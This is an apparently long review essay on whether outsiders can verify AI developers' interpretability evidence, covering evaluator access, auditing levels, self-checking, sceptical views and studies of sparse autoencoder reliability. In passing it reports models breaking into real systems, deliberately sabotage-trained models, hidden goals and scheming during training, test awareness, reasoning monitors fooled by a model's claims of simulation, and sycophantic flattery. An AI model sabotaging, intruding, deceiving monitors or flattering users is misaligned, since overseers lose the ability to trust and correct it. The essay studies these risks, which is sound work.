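1. Evaluators should get a minimum level of access that includes the model's unedited reasoning, its intermediate activations, the ability to fine-tune it, and versions with fewer safeguards.
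2. If a company suppresses test awareness by steering during its own evaluations, outside evaluators should get a version of the model that they can steer in the same way (a "steerable endpoint").
3. Whatever other access the company's own evaluators relied on, outsiders should get the equivalent, unless the company can show that they don't need it.

The third part puts the burden of proof on the company. There is some precedent for sharing this material, though not with outside researchers. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models already counts activations, where appropriate, as part of adequate access for in-house evaluators.

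A steerable endpoint would let an outsider repeat Anthropic's experiment on Claude Mythos Preview, in which suppressing test awareness made the model somewhat more cooperative with misuse. But if the endpoint offered only Anthropic's steering vectors, the outsider would have to rely on Anthropic's choices. To test whether those vectors also suppress ordinary caution, the outsider would need to build other vectors for comparison, which requires access to activations and permission to alter them. The first two parts of the proposal are therefore much more useful together than separately.

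By October 2026, Apollo Research was also calling for evaluators to be embedded in AI companies. Apollo evaluates models for the leading developers and would benefit professionally from deeper access, so it is not disinterested either.

### Auditing the whole company

*Frontier AI Auditing*, the January 2026 report by Brundage and colleagues, proposes auditing companies as well as models. An accurate audit of one model can still misjudge the risk if the company is running a more dangerous version internally or has changed the system since the test. The report sorts audits into four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) according to how much the auditor has to take on trust.

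| Level | Duration | Access to the model | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | A few weeks | Inputs, outputs and written reasoning | $300,000–600,000 |
| AAL-2 | Months | Some internal information | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3 | Several years, ongoing | Full, including internals | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4 | Continuous | Full, with checks for deliberate deception | Several million dollars a year |

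Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the starting point for all frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading ones. An AAL-1 auditor could not check an interpretability finding. An AAL-2 auditor would rerun a sample of the company's evaluations and confirm that the tested model is the one in use, which would help with results like Anthropic's, obtained on an early version of Mythos Preview. Whether that auditor could redo a steering experiment would depend on which model internals the company made available. Auditors would get full access only at AAL-3, which Brundage and colleagues considered very difficult at the time but possibly achievable by early 2027. So even an ambitious auditing plan would at first leave much of the interpretability evidence unchecked.

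### Checking methods or checking claims

Some people who want outside checks think it is enough for the research community to test the methods openly. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) stops short of saying this, but its proposals fit the view well. It proposes a platform where researchers can post critiques, failed replications and partial results at any time, guidelines based on what works, and a way to track which arguments each claim depends on. Researchers can do most of this on open models. The work costs little, and critics who have no contract with a developer don't have to worry about losing access.

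The other version holds that outsiders must check the actual model. The Apollo post on training runs gives an example that work on open models could never settle, the claim that no intermediate version of a model was gaming its training in pursuit of a badly misaligned goal. The post gives a somewhat over 50% chance that scheming, if it arises, would be detectable at some point late in training but much harder to detect in the finished model. To check this claim, an outsider would need the intermediate versions and probably some of the training data.

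Analysts' choices are a reason to favour claim checks, because a developer makes those choices again each time it applies a method. Claim checks matter most for findings that a release decision depends on. They matter much less for leads, such as the one that explained Opus 4.6's odd Russian replies, because researchers can confirm leads by other means.

But checking a developer's claim is of little use unless the method behind it has also been checked. If nobody knows whether a method can detect hidden goals, an outsider who reruns it and also finds nothing has mostly confirmed that the developer ran it properly. Few people can do this work, so it would make sense to establish a method's detection rate on open models first, and then use the scarce access to closed models to check the claims that matter most.

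### Auditing without settled standards

Financial auditors compare a company's accounts with accounting rules, and aviation regulators compare an aircraft with certification requirements, but interpretability has no equivalent standard. Brundage and colleagues, who borrow heavily from both industries, concede that frontier AI has no generally accepted audit criteria detailed enough to use. Critics can therefore object that the analogy fails. Mahale writes that "an audit means two auditors reach the same conclusion", but Mahale's own results suggest that two competent analysts often wouldn't. If a developer found no sign of deception and an auditor using other settings found some, neither would have shown the other to be wrong. If they happened to agree, the auditor's approval could make a fragile result seem more reliable than it is.

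Defenders of outside checks reply that unsettled standards make scrutiny more necessary. Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, accept a related complaint, that the infrastructure for outside evaluation does not exist yet. They consider this a reason to hurry, because early decisions will shape the industry's norms and bad habits will be hard to reform later. The history of aviation and auditing partly supports them, since outside scrutiny in both industries began long before the rules took their present form. American aviation standards became much stricter after accidents such as the 1956 collision over the Grand Canyon, and the United States created its oversight board for auditors only after accounting scandals like Enron's. But even in 1950 an accountant could check a company's records by counting its cash, and it's not obvious what an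 outside researcher could check a feature labelled "deception" against.

A more practical reply is to measure the disagreement. Under Mahale's protocol, a company would list every setting that a competent analyst could defend, run them all, and report what share support its claim. A regulator that tolerated 20% disagreement would accept claims supported by at least 80% of the settings. In the GPT-2 experiment, 41% supported the leading claim. The regulator would not have to decide which setting is correct, but somebody would have to check that the company had not omitted settings that undercut its claim. Brundage and colleagues similarly suggest tracking whether auditors who see the same evidence reach similar conclusions.

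These replies support outside criticism better than outside certification. To certify a finding, an auditor needs some agreement about which analyses count. A critic only has to show that the finding disappears under another reasonable analysis, which is already possible with access to the model. Until standards improve, outside reviewers will probably be more useful if they publish what they tried and how the results changed than if they issue a pass or fail.

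## The views that developers can check themselves or that the evidence matters too little

Companies already pay some of their own staff to criticise their safety evidence. Anthropic published its pilot report on Claude Opus 4 with reviews by its own Alignment Stress-Testing team and by METR. Bowman (2025), the report's first author, recalls in *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* that the internal team had the same information as the authors, checked the facts and redid much of the analysis. The team disputed some of the framing but agreed that the risk was very low.

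One view is that developers should do most of the checking themselves, because they are their own best critics. Hardly anyone defends this view without qualification, and Anthropic and OpenAI both invite outsiders in. But the reasons the two companies give for relying on their own staff, and for limiting what outsiders see, make a serious case for it. A separate group of sceptics thinks interpretability should carry so little weight in a safety case that verifying it is not a priority.

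### What insiders know

The Opus 4 report took about six months, and Bowman says the last several were spent mostly on gathering information. The authors had to talk to hundreds of people to find out who would notice if the model did something strange, whom they would tell and how quickly anyone would respond. They learned, for example, that a file-permissions problem nobody had been tracking mattered to two or three of the nine routes to catastrophe they were considering. An outside reviewer could have asked about file permissions, but would have needed some reason to.

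Interpretability probably depends on this sort of knowledge too. Whoever trained a sparse autoencoder knows which concepts it tends to miss, and remembers the unpublished results that didn't hold up when rechecked.

Some checks also need resources that few outsiders have. Before OpenAI released its open-weight model gpt-oss, it fine-tuned the model to find out how dangerous a malicious user could make it in biology and cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) says the company asked outsiders to review this work rather than repeat it because the infrastructure and expertise are uncommon outside the major laboratories. The reviewers spent several weeks on the methods and results, and their recommendations changed the final procedure. OpenAI recorded which recommendations it adopted and gave reasons for rejecting the others.

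### Developers' criticism of their own tools

A careful developer can also check one method against another. When Anthropic investigated how its models had broken into real systems, its researchers read the models' written reasoning, interrupted copies of the transcripts to ask the models questions, and reran edited transcripts. They also examined activations using NLAs and a "template lens", which scores how closely an activation resembles the average activation before a given word. Because NLAs can produce false details and the lens scores only single words, the researchers gave more weight to concepts that both tools indicated.

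Anthropic then told readers that it trusted the written reasoning and the answers to questions most, because researchers have more experience interpreting them. It was less sure of the interpretability results and the reruns, which are sensitive to implementation details and leave more room for interpretation. Anthropic volunteered this criticism of its own work, and Mahale's experiment on GPT-2 supports much the same criticism of circuit discovery.

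Anthropic has also made more embarrassing admissions. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, lists several from the company's August 2026 report, including that it had exposed models' reasoning to a good deal of grading pressure, trained directly on misaligned behaviour during a production run, and let unmonitored agents run with access to sensitive resources. Outsiders would have had little chance of discovering any of this themselves.

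Developers can also run tests that would be hard to run anywhere else. Anthropic trained three versions of an internal model to sabotage the company, for instance by deleting data, and tested whether its pre-release audits would detect them. This was an attempt to measure how often the audits catch such models, which is what readers most need to know when an audit finds no problems. But these models sabotaged overtly, and a model that hid its sabotage would be a harder test.

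### Reasons for limiting access

By default, OpenAI gives assessors access to models that it intends to release. When an evaluation requires more, it provides further access under strict security, such as a version that answers harmful requests. Access to weights carries an additional risk, because anyone who obtained a copy could remove the model's safeguards and run it without supervision. That risk is a good reason not to send weights to a university, but a weaker reason not to let an outsider read or steer activations through a controlled interface, which need not expose the weights.

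An outside reviewer has partly endorsed trade secrets as a reason for secrecy. Anthropic removed details from the public version of the Opus 4 report about how it filters training data, how it trains models and how its models differ from one generation to the next. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) compared this version with the original and found the redactions justified on balance. The details could plausibly have helped competitors, and METR thought publishing them would have done little for safety, or even harmed it.

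External review also takes time. Claude Opus 4 came out in May 2025, METR officially began its review on August 20, and the report and reviews appeared on October 28. Bowman says external review was "tricky to set up", and that it took a few attempts to settle what METR should ask for and how Anthropic should share it. A review that appears five months after a release can't inform the decision to release. Internal reviewers can start while the model is still in training, and they don't need a new contract each time.

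### What outside questions turned up

The best reply to the case for self-checking comes from the same pilot. METR sent Anthropic a list of assumptions that its assessment would depend on. Several concerned the model's written reasoning, including whether training had penalised the model for writing about deception or other misbehaviour. A model trained that way may stop writing such thoughts down but still act on them, so their absence from its reasoning would be weaker evidence of good intentions.

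Anthropic first answered that training had put negligible pressure on the reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found evidence that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report. METR says its request prompted the correction, even though an internal team with full access was reviewing the same report. Bowman and colleagues say that drafting the report and working with both review teams supported changes to how Anthropic trains models, aimed at keeping the models' reasoning faithful and easy to monitor.

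METR also questioned how much Anthropic could infer from trials in which auditors had found behaviours planted in a model. The planted behaviours were broad, common and easy to trigger, so finding them was weak evidence that an audit would catch a subtle or rare problem. An earlier version of METR's review listed 6 significant issues and 17 minor ones. The published version lists 3 significant issues and 9 minor ones, some of them new.

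Something similar happened with the break-ins. In July 2026 Anthropic searched roughly 141,000 transcripts and reported three incidents. In August, staff assembling transcripts for METR noticed a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

In both cases Anthropic's own staff found the mistake, but only after an outsider had asked for something. So outsiders can be useful without knowing a system better than its developer, as long as they can ask awkward questions and the developer has to answer them properly. The evidence has limits, though. METR still agreed that the risk from Opus 4 was very low, and it managed to interview only one employee to check the company's answers. Neither correction involved a reading of activations, so these cases don't show that outsiders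 would catch errors in such readings.

Published admissions are also an unreliable measure of candour, because readers can't tell whether a company that publishes six damaging results had six or sixty. OpenAI gives protection against "self-confirmation" as a reason to bring in outside assessors. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, The Next Web's article on Anthropic's August report, noted that the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust had not used its power to demand an outside review.

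### The case for giving interpretability little weight

All this assumes that the evidence is worth checking. Neel Nanda leads a team at Google DeepMind that works on mechanistic interpretability, the branch of interpretability that tries to reverse-engineer a model's components and how they interact. Nanda helped found mechanistic interpretability and once believed that it offered a realistic path to highly reliable safeguards, but argued in 2025 that it would not reliably find deceptive AI.

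The argument was a response to a hope that many researchers shared. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had written an essay urging faster progress on interpretability. He suggested that looking inside models might let people block all jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards) systematically, instead of finding them one at a time. The hope is especially appealing for deception, because a deceptive model can give whatever answers its testers want to hear, but faking its internal processes seems much harder.

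Nanda thinks this reasoning holds behavioural tests to a stricter standard than interpretability. Interpretability tools also have errors, and models may contain a long tail of odd special-case rules alongside their more orderly structure. Nanda guesses that deception would be in the orderly part, but can't be sure. A capable enough model might even learn to arrange its computations so that the tools couldn't read them.

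Proving that a model has no deceptive mechanism is the hardest problem, because nobody knows whether researchers would need to understand 90% or 99.99% of the model to be confident that they hadn't missed one. Nanda tentatively suggests that a "highly reliable" safeguard against superintelligence might have a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe. Even a less demanding target is difficult. If a reader starts with a 10% probability that a model has a hidden goal, one clean audit lowers that probability below 0.1% only if the audit would detect more than 99% of hidden goals.

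Nanda was not very confident about this forecast, partly because large numbers of AI researchers might find much better methods. The forecast was also not an argument for abandoning the field. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) explains that by December 2025 the DeepMind team had moved from trying to understand models completely to work that it could test on current ones. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, Nanda described becoming "a big convert to probes", a simple technique that works.

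AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety and Laura Hiscott, is harsher. They compare a large model to the weather, which meteorologists don't predict by following individual molecules. The weights of an advanced model fill terabytes, while an explanation a person can hold in mind might fill a kilobyte, a compression of more than a billion to one. They argue that this compression loses the unusual cases, which are often the dangerous ones.

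Hendrycks and Hiscott also think interpretability research has a poor record. Saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly influenced a model, barely changed when researchers randomised some of the model's layers. A neuron in the language model BERT seemed to respond to one kind of sentence until researchers tried another dataset. DeepMind spent months identifying the components of its 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla that carried out one task, but those components performed worse when the task's format changed slightly. Hendrycks and Hiscott describe the field's returns as "roughly nonexistent" and want it to get fewer resources.

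The compression argument is weaker than it seems, because a safety case doesn't need a one-paragraph summary of everything a model does. It might need only to establish whether one kind of computation occurs, which could be feasible even if the rest of the model stayed obscure. Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, adds that people built neural networks and can study them as closed, deterministic systems. Biologists continue their research without either advantage. The point about unusual cases is harder to answer, because a claim that a model has no hidden goal has to cover those cases.

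Hendrycks and Hiscott's preferred alternative is representation engineering, a set of techniques that Hendrycks helped develop. It involves finding patterns of activity across many neurons and using them to monitor or change behaviour, which is similar to probing and steering. Anthropic used vectors of this kind to suppress test awareness in Claude Mythos Preview, so the critique applies much more to sparse autoencoders and attribution graphs than to that experiment.

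Potts, a Stanford researcher who thinks interpretability is critical work, conceded in August 2025 that they could not name a safety success story for it. When a version of GPT-4o began flattering its users excessively, people noticed the problem from the model's behaviour, and OpenAI fixed it by changing the later stages of training and the system prompt. As far as the public knows, nobody traced the problem to a particular circuit or activation. If Potts's livelihood depended on judging a model's risk, Potts would rely on large teams of people and AIs trying to make the model misbehave, and use interpretability to support them.

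### One layer among several

Nanda wants to keep interpretability as one of several imperfect defences. A defence that misses many cases can still be useful, but its value depends on which cases it misses. Suppose behavioural tests catch 80 of 100 deceptive models, and an interpretability method catches 50. If the method's misses are unrelated to the tests' misses, it catches 10 of the 20 models that the tests missed. At best it catches all 20, and at worst it catches none of them, because the tests had already caught all 50 of the models it catches.

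Overall accuracy therefore matters less than accuracy on models that behave well when tested. These models are also the hardest to study because researchers have few confirmed examples. A method that works on models that readily reveal their planted goals when asked may add little to asking them.

The other layers have weaknesses too. Nanda considers monitoring a model's written reasoning an easier and probably better first choice than interpretability, but this monitoring can fail when the reasoning is misleading. Anthropic tested new monitors of this kind on the break-ins and found that they would have missed the worst one, because they accepted Claude Mythos 5's repeated statements that its surroundings were simulated. Other safeguards, including classifiers that block cyberattacks, would have caught that incident, so it doesn't show that interpretability was needed.

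People who want outside checks can accept much of the sceptics' case. Their best reply is that somebody has to establish how little weight the evidence deserves. The sceptics learned from researchers' tests that saliency maps and the BERT neuron were misleading, and newer methods need the same testing. Readers can also be reassured by evidence even when it is called minor. In its 2025 review, METR asked Anthropic to say which evidence was critical, meaning that the conclusion would change if that evidence were wrong. If developers did this for interpretability evidence, readers could see when they could safely ignore it.

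Interpretability evidence may also come to matter more. In its review of Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) said its main disagreement concerned the risk that the model's awareness of being tested had weakened the alignment assessment. Potts likewise expects behavioural tests to start failing as the stakes rise. Developers would then have to rely more on what they find inside the model, so it would be better to check the tools before that happens. For now, there is a good argument against using scarce access to check every interpretability claim in a system card, but a much weaker one against testing the methods on open models, which would show whether the sceptics are right.

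### Where the views part

Most of the disagreement comes down to four questions:

1. Do the methods work? If sparse autoencoders, written explanations and attribution graphs are badly unreliable, the sceptics are right to give them little weight.
2. Do outsiders find what insiders miss? For interpretability, the answer depends on what outsiders have found when testing the methods, and on whether the developers already knew.
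3. Do outsiders need access to the model? Developers often offer documents, answers and reviews of their methods instead, which may be enough to expose a bad argument but not to repeat an experiment.
4. Does access cost independence? Assessors who work with OpenAI sign confidentiality agreements, and the contract terms it has published require its written approval before they publish their work. If such terms discourage criticism, an assessor with full access could be less useful than a critic who works only on open models and can publish anything.

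## Do sparse autoencoders recover a model's real features?

Anthropic researchers once hoped to list every feature in a model. A complete list might let someone check a safety property directly, such as that the model will never lie. Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, point out that this hope depends on a model's activations splitting into features in one correct way, and on sparse autoencoders (SAEs) finding it.

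Nobody has a correct list of a trained language model's features, so researchers have tested for what they would expect to see if a sparse autoencoder (SAE) had found them. An SAE should find more features in a trained model than in a random one. Two SAEs trained on the same activations should find the same features, and a larger SAE should add features without rearranging the old ones. When researchers make up the features themselves, an SAE should find those too.

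### Autoencoders trained on random models

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), Heap, Lawson and colleagues at the University of Bristol trained SAEs on language models that had learned nothing. They used the open Pythia models, which have 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and either replaced the weights with random numbers of a similar size or used the weights from before the first training step. A language model then described 100 latents from each SAE, and the researchers scored the descriptions by how well they predicted where the latents were active.

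In many settings the random models scored about as well as the trained ones, though the gap was wider in the smallest models. In 2023 Anthropic had run a similar comparison on a single-layer model, and the scores distinguished the trained model from the random one. A check that works on a toy model may therefore stop working on a larger one.

Random networks can have interpretable latents because a given word still enters the network as the same list of numbers every time. Suppose an activation x is a sum of a few features, x = Dz, where z lists their strengths and D holds their directions. Multiplying x by a random matrix W gives

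Wx = (WD)z

The directions have changed from D to WD, but each text has the same few features as before, so an SAE can still find them. Real layers also contain nonlinear steps, but in toy experiments a small random network with such steps seemed to preserve this structure or even strengthen it.

In one untrained Pythia model, for example, a latent responded to the word "trainers" whether the text was about a tennis club or Asics shoes. As a control, Heap and colleagues fed a trained model fresh random numbers for every token, so that no word had a consistent representation. Descriptions of the latents then scored near chance.

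The trained models' latents did differ in one way, responding to a wider range of tokens in later layers, where the random models' latents mostly responded to one or a few. The average description score doesn't capture this difference. Heap and colleagues therefore don't conclude that SAEs learn nothing from trained models, but their experiment shows that a high average score doesn't prove the latents reflect something the model learned.

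### Choosing a null model

A random network used this way is a null model, a model in which the claimed finding should be absent. If a method reports the finding there anyway, the result is a false positive. The randomised copies that *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends for comparison are also null models.

The right control depends on the claim being tested. Almost any SAE would beat Heap and colleagues' noise control, because that control destroys the identity of the words. A random network that preserves the words is harder to beat, and is the relevant control for the claim that training produced the feature.

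The "trainers" latent is arguably not a false positive. Heap and colleagues concede that a random network performs a simple computation, and that an SAE might be describing it faithfully. But this does little to support safety claims, because a developer who reports a "deception" latent presumably means more than that the word "deception" appeared in the text.

### Different seeds, different dictionaries

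An SAE starts training from random weights, which depend on a number called the seed. If SAEs find a model's real features, the seed shouldn't matter much. Paulo and Belrose, of the nonprofit research group EleutherAI, trained two SAEs on activations from the sixth layer of Pythia 160M, each with about 33,000 latents. They used the same 8 billion tokens in the same order for both and changed only the seed.

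Paulo and Belrose compared the two SAEs' latents by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. An algorithm paired the latents one-to-one to maximize total similarity. They ran it once on the encoder weights, which determine when a latent is active, and once on the decoder directions. They counted a feature as shared only if both runs produced the same pair, with a similarity of at least 0.7 each time. A similarity of 0.7 corresponds to an angle of about 45 degrees, which is close in a space with hundreds of dimensions, where two random directions are almost always nearly perpendicular.

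Only 42% of the latents passed. For SAEs with 131,000 latents trained on the larger Llama 3 8B, 30% passed. When Paulo and Belrose trained nine SAEs on Pythia, about 35% of a typical SAE's latents had no match in any of the other eight.

At least some of the unmatched latents were meaningful. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted its activity with a score of 0.865 out of 1. Its assigned counterpart in the other SAE pointed in an almost perpendicular direction. So a single SAE probably misses many concepts that another training run would find. Either an unlucky random seed or small size could therefore explain why Anthropic's SAEs had no feature for awareness of a grader in Claude Mythos Preview.

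The overlap depends on how the SAEs are designed and trained. TopK SAEs, which keep a fixed number of the most active latents and set the rest to zero, agreed with each other less than basic SAEs did. Earlier studies of small, basic SAEs on GPT-2 found that more than 90% of latents were shared. Longer training increased agreement, while larger dictionaries reduced it.

Outside researchers can also overestimate how well features match when SAEs share a random seed. Another team matched features between neighbouring layers of Google's Gemma 2, using SAEs that Google DeepMind had published. Paulo and Belrose learned privately from DeepMind that it had started all of those SAEs from the same seed, and they think the team's positive result probably depended on this.

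### What the unstable latents are

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) partly defend SAEs in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. The team, from the company T-Tech, trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2 with different seeds and estimated how often each latent reappeared. About 52% of latents were stable, appearing in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% were unstable, appearing in at most 5%. These figures aren't comparable with Paulo and Belrose's, because this study used smaller dictionaries and required only similar decoder directions for a match.

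Gerasimov and colleagues deleted random sets of stable latents and sets of unstable latents four times as large, since unstable latents are active less often. Deleting the unstable latents barely affected the reconstruction or the model's predictions, while deleting the stable ones did much more damage. The unstable latents also tended to represent trivial things such as punctuation and fragments of words.

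The unstable latents in different SAEs pointed in different directions, but together they covered much the same region of the activation space, so they weren't pure noise. Two SAEs may use different axes for the same region, just as one can describe any position on a map by its distance north and east or by its distance north-east and north-west. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this with made-up data, in which 80 features had independent directions and another 20 shared a single plane. SAEs recovered the 80 almost perfectly with every seed, but a latent for one of the 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time.

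Unlike description scores, stability also distinguishes a trained model from a random one. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable latents fell sharply, although descriptions of the latents could still score well.

This makes the seed problem less serious for a model's common features. It is less reassuring about hidden goals, because Gerasimov and colleagues measured the latents' effects on ordinary text. A latent that is active on one token in a million will have almost no average effect on such text, even if its effect is large when it is active.

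More training data helps, but nobody knows how much. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues at IBM, the Indian Institute of Science and the University of Virginia compared SAEs trained on small samples with a reference SAE trained on 500 million tokens (*Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, 2026). For one design on Gemma 2 2B, only 2% of features matched the reference after 5 million tokens, and 29% after 50 million. Yet at 5 million tokens, the SAE already reconstructed the model's activations nearly as well as the reference did, and the descriptions of its features sometimes scored higher. Someone who looked only at these usual scores could easily have thought the small SAE needed no more training.

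Ghosh and colleagues also prove that, as the data grows, SAEs trained on a fixed fraction of it and on all of it will converge on the same features if four conditions hold. One condition is that all the best possible dictionaries contain the same features, which critics doubt. In Gerasimov and colleagues' experiments, the share of unstable latents stopped falling at about 8%, even with 10 billion tokens.

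### Larger dictionaries don't settle it

Whoever trains an SAE also has to choose how many latents it has. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested whether any size yields a canonical set of features, meaning one that is unique, complete and atomic (impossible to break down further). The team included people from Durham University, Decode Research and Apollo Research, as well as independent researchers. The work was not done entirely outside the AI labs, since Neel Nanda of DeepMind was also an author and two of the SAEs tested were DeepMind's.

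To test completeness, the researchers inserted latents from a larger SAE into a smaller one. A latent that improved the reconstruction carried information the smaller SAE had missed, while one that made it worse duplicated something already there. They tested eight GPT-2 SAEs, ranging from 768 to 98,304 latents, and DeepMind's two SAEs for Gemma 2 2B. The larger SAEs contained both kinds of latent. For example, a GPT-2 SAE with 1,536 latents had one for the phrase "make sure", and the 768-latent SAE had no similar latent.

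Smaller SAEs are incomplete, which is not very surprising. The test of atomicity is more damaging because it suggests that a larger SAE doesn't fix the problem. For example, a model might use six features to represent three colours and three shapes. A small SAE might have one latent for each feature, and would use two of them for a blue square. A larger SAE could have a latent for each of the nine combinations and use only one. Training rewards sparsity, so it favours the nine combinations, even though the model uses six features.

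Leask and colleagues found signs that SAE latents aren't atomic by training a second SAE on the decoder directions of the first. The second SAE split a latent for Albert Einstein into pieces that included scientists, famous people, Germany, astronomy and words starting with a capital E. A language model shown descriptions of such pieces picked the right original latent out of five 73% of the time, against 20% by chance. But the pieces accounted for only 55% of the variation in the directions, so they may leave out something about Einstein. The second SAE is also trained to be sparse, like the first, so its pieces aren't necessarily atomic either.

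These results don't prove that a model has no canonical features, and Leask and colleagues say they are uncertain whether such features exist. They recommend trying several autoencoder sizes and using whichever suits the task. A developer who follows this advice to support a safety claim makes one more choice that readers need to know about.

### A latent with exceptions

Feature absorption is a more specific fault, and probably the easiest to misread. Suppose an SAE has a latent for words starting with L and another for the word "lion". The general latent is often inactive on "lion", even though the word starts with L.

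The sparsity penalty explains why. Suppose the model represents "lion" as the sum of two perpendicular directions of length 1, one for starting with L and one for everything else about the word. An SAE with a latent for each direction needs both at a strength of 1, so the penalty is 2α. But if the "lion" latent tilts until it points halfway between the two directions, it can reconstruct the activation exactly on its own at a strength of √2, and the penalty falls to about 1.41α. Training therefore favours the tilted latent, which has absorbed the information about the first letter. The first-letter latent still activates on "lamp" and "letter", so anyone who looked at its strongest examples would label it "starts with L" and not notice that it fails to activate on "lion".

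Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, measured how often this happens. They chose first letters because anyone can check the right answer. According to *Tree SAE* (2026), which reuses the test, researchers first find the direction in the activations that corresponds to a letter, then pick the latents that best detect the letter and count the cases in which those latents fail. Chanin and colleagues found absorption in DeepMind's public SAEs for Gemma 2 and measured it in SAEs for small Llama and Qwen models. Among the DeepMind SAEs, it was more common in the wider and sparser ones, so again a bigger dictionary doesn't help.

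An auditor who used a "deception" latent to detect deception could run into the same problem. The latent might activate on most kinds of deception but not on one that has its own latent. Researchers can find the exceptions for first letters by checking the spelling, but nobody has an equivalent reference for deception.

Absorption also limits what agreement between seeds can show. Paulo and Belrose, and later Gerasimov and colleagues, found that TopK SAEs agreed more when fewer latents could be active at once, but greater sparsity also makes absorption worse. Sparsity pushes every SAE towards the same shortcuts, so two SAEs could agree on a latent that is wrong in both.

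### Recovering features that researchers made up

The broadest test so far is *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), by Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues at HSE University, the Applied AI Institute and other institutions. They first tested SAEs on artificial activations, so that they knew the true features. They drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and built each activation from about 20 of them, at varying strengths. They also gave the SAEs the correct number of latents and the correct sparsity, an advantage SAEs never have in practice.

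They tried four designs: TopK, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka. BatchTopK fixes the average number of active latents over a batch of activations, JumpReLU learns a threshold for each latent, and Matryoshka arranges latents in a hierarchy. They scored the reconstructions by explained variance, which is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for one no better than always guessing the average activation.

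When every feature was equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. The other three autoencoders had an explained variance of about 0.67 but recovered almost none of the features; BatchTopK found three of the 3,200.

Korznikov and colleagues then made some features much more common than others, as they are in real text. The rarest feature appeared in about one activation in 300,000, and the most common in one in 16. All four designs now explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features, while the other three recovered only 7–9%, nearly all of which were among the most common.

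An SAE can do this well on reconstruction because common features make up most of the total. With these frequencies, the most common 8% account for about 55% of occurrences. The SAE can approximate much of the rest with mixtures of its other latents, because 3,200 directions in 100 dimensions overlap heavily. Good reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that an SAE has found rare features, which might well include a hidden goal that the model seldom acts on.

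### Building partly random autoencoders

For real activations, Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary SAEs with deliberately handicapped ones. If the usual tests measure whether an SAE has learned real features, they reasoned, the handicapped versions should do much worse. There were three:

1. In the frozen decoder, each latent's direction is random and never changes. Training adjusts only when and how strongly the latents are active.
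2. In the soft-frozen decoder, the directions start out random and can move a little. After each training step, the program pulls back any direction whose cosine similarity with its starting point has fallen below 0.8.
3. In the frozen encoder, the weights that determine which activations trigger a latent are random and never change. Training adjusts only the thresholds and the decoder.

The researchers trained them on 500 million tokens, using two layers of Gemma 2 2B and one of Llama 3 8B. They then ran standard tests. The probing test measures whether one latent can identify a concept, such as the topic of a news story, and guessing would score 0.5. The editing test swaps latent values between, say, "Paris" and "Tokyo", and checks whether the model now places Paris in Japan while still saying that people there speak French. These are the results for BatchTopK at the middle layer of Gemma:

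| Version | Explained variance | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Descriptions of latents scored 0.88 for accuracy in the soft-frozen SAE and 0.90 in the fully trained one. Even with a frozen encoder, about 30% of latents scored above 0.7. Some latents in the restricted SAEs seemed to represent quite abstract ideas, such as deadlines and kindness.

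### How random the baselines really are

Korznikov and colleagues conclude that their baselines match fully trained SAEs, and that the standard tests therefore can't show that an SAE has learned meaningful features. The second conclusion is better supported than the first.

No baseline matched the trained SAE on everything. The frozen decoder came closest on probing and the soft-frozen decoder came closest on editing. Across the layers and designs that the researchers compared statistically, fully trained SAEs were significantly better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for probing and 20 of 30 for editing. Each comparison used only three seeds, so some real differences may have gone undetected.

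The editing results are also less informative than they look. The score averages two things, whether the intended fact changed and whether other facts stayed the same. An edit that did nothing would score about 0.5, because it would fail the first test and pass the second. On Llama, one baseline that had failed to reconstruct anything still scored 0.485, against 0.527 for the fully trained SAE. Scores at the later Gemma layer were similarly low. Editing barely worked for any method at those two layers, so the only meaningful comparison is at the middle Gemma layer, where the soft-frozen decoder matched the trained SAE.

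But the soft-frozen SAE could still have learned a good deal about the model's features, because its latents can move a long way towards them. Korznikov and colleagues correctly calculate that the chance of any of its 73,728 latents being able to line up exactly with a given feature is less than 1 in 10³¹⁴, but a latent can still line up partially. A direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can have a similarity of 0.6 to almost any feature, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. Two random directions in this space typically have a similarity of about 0.02.

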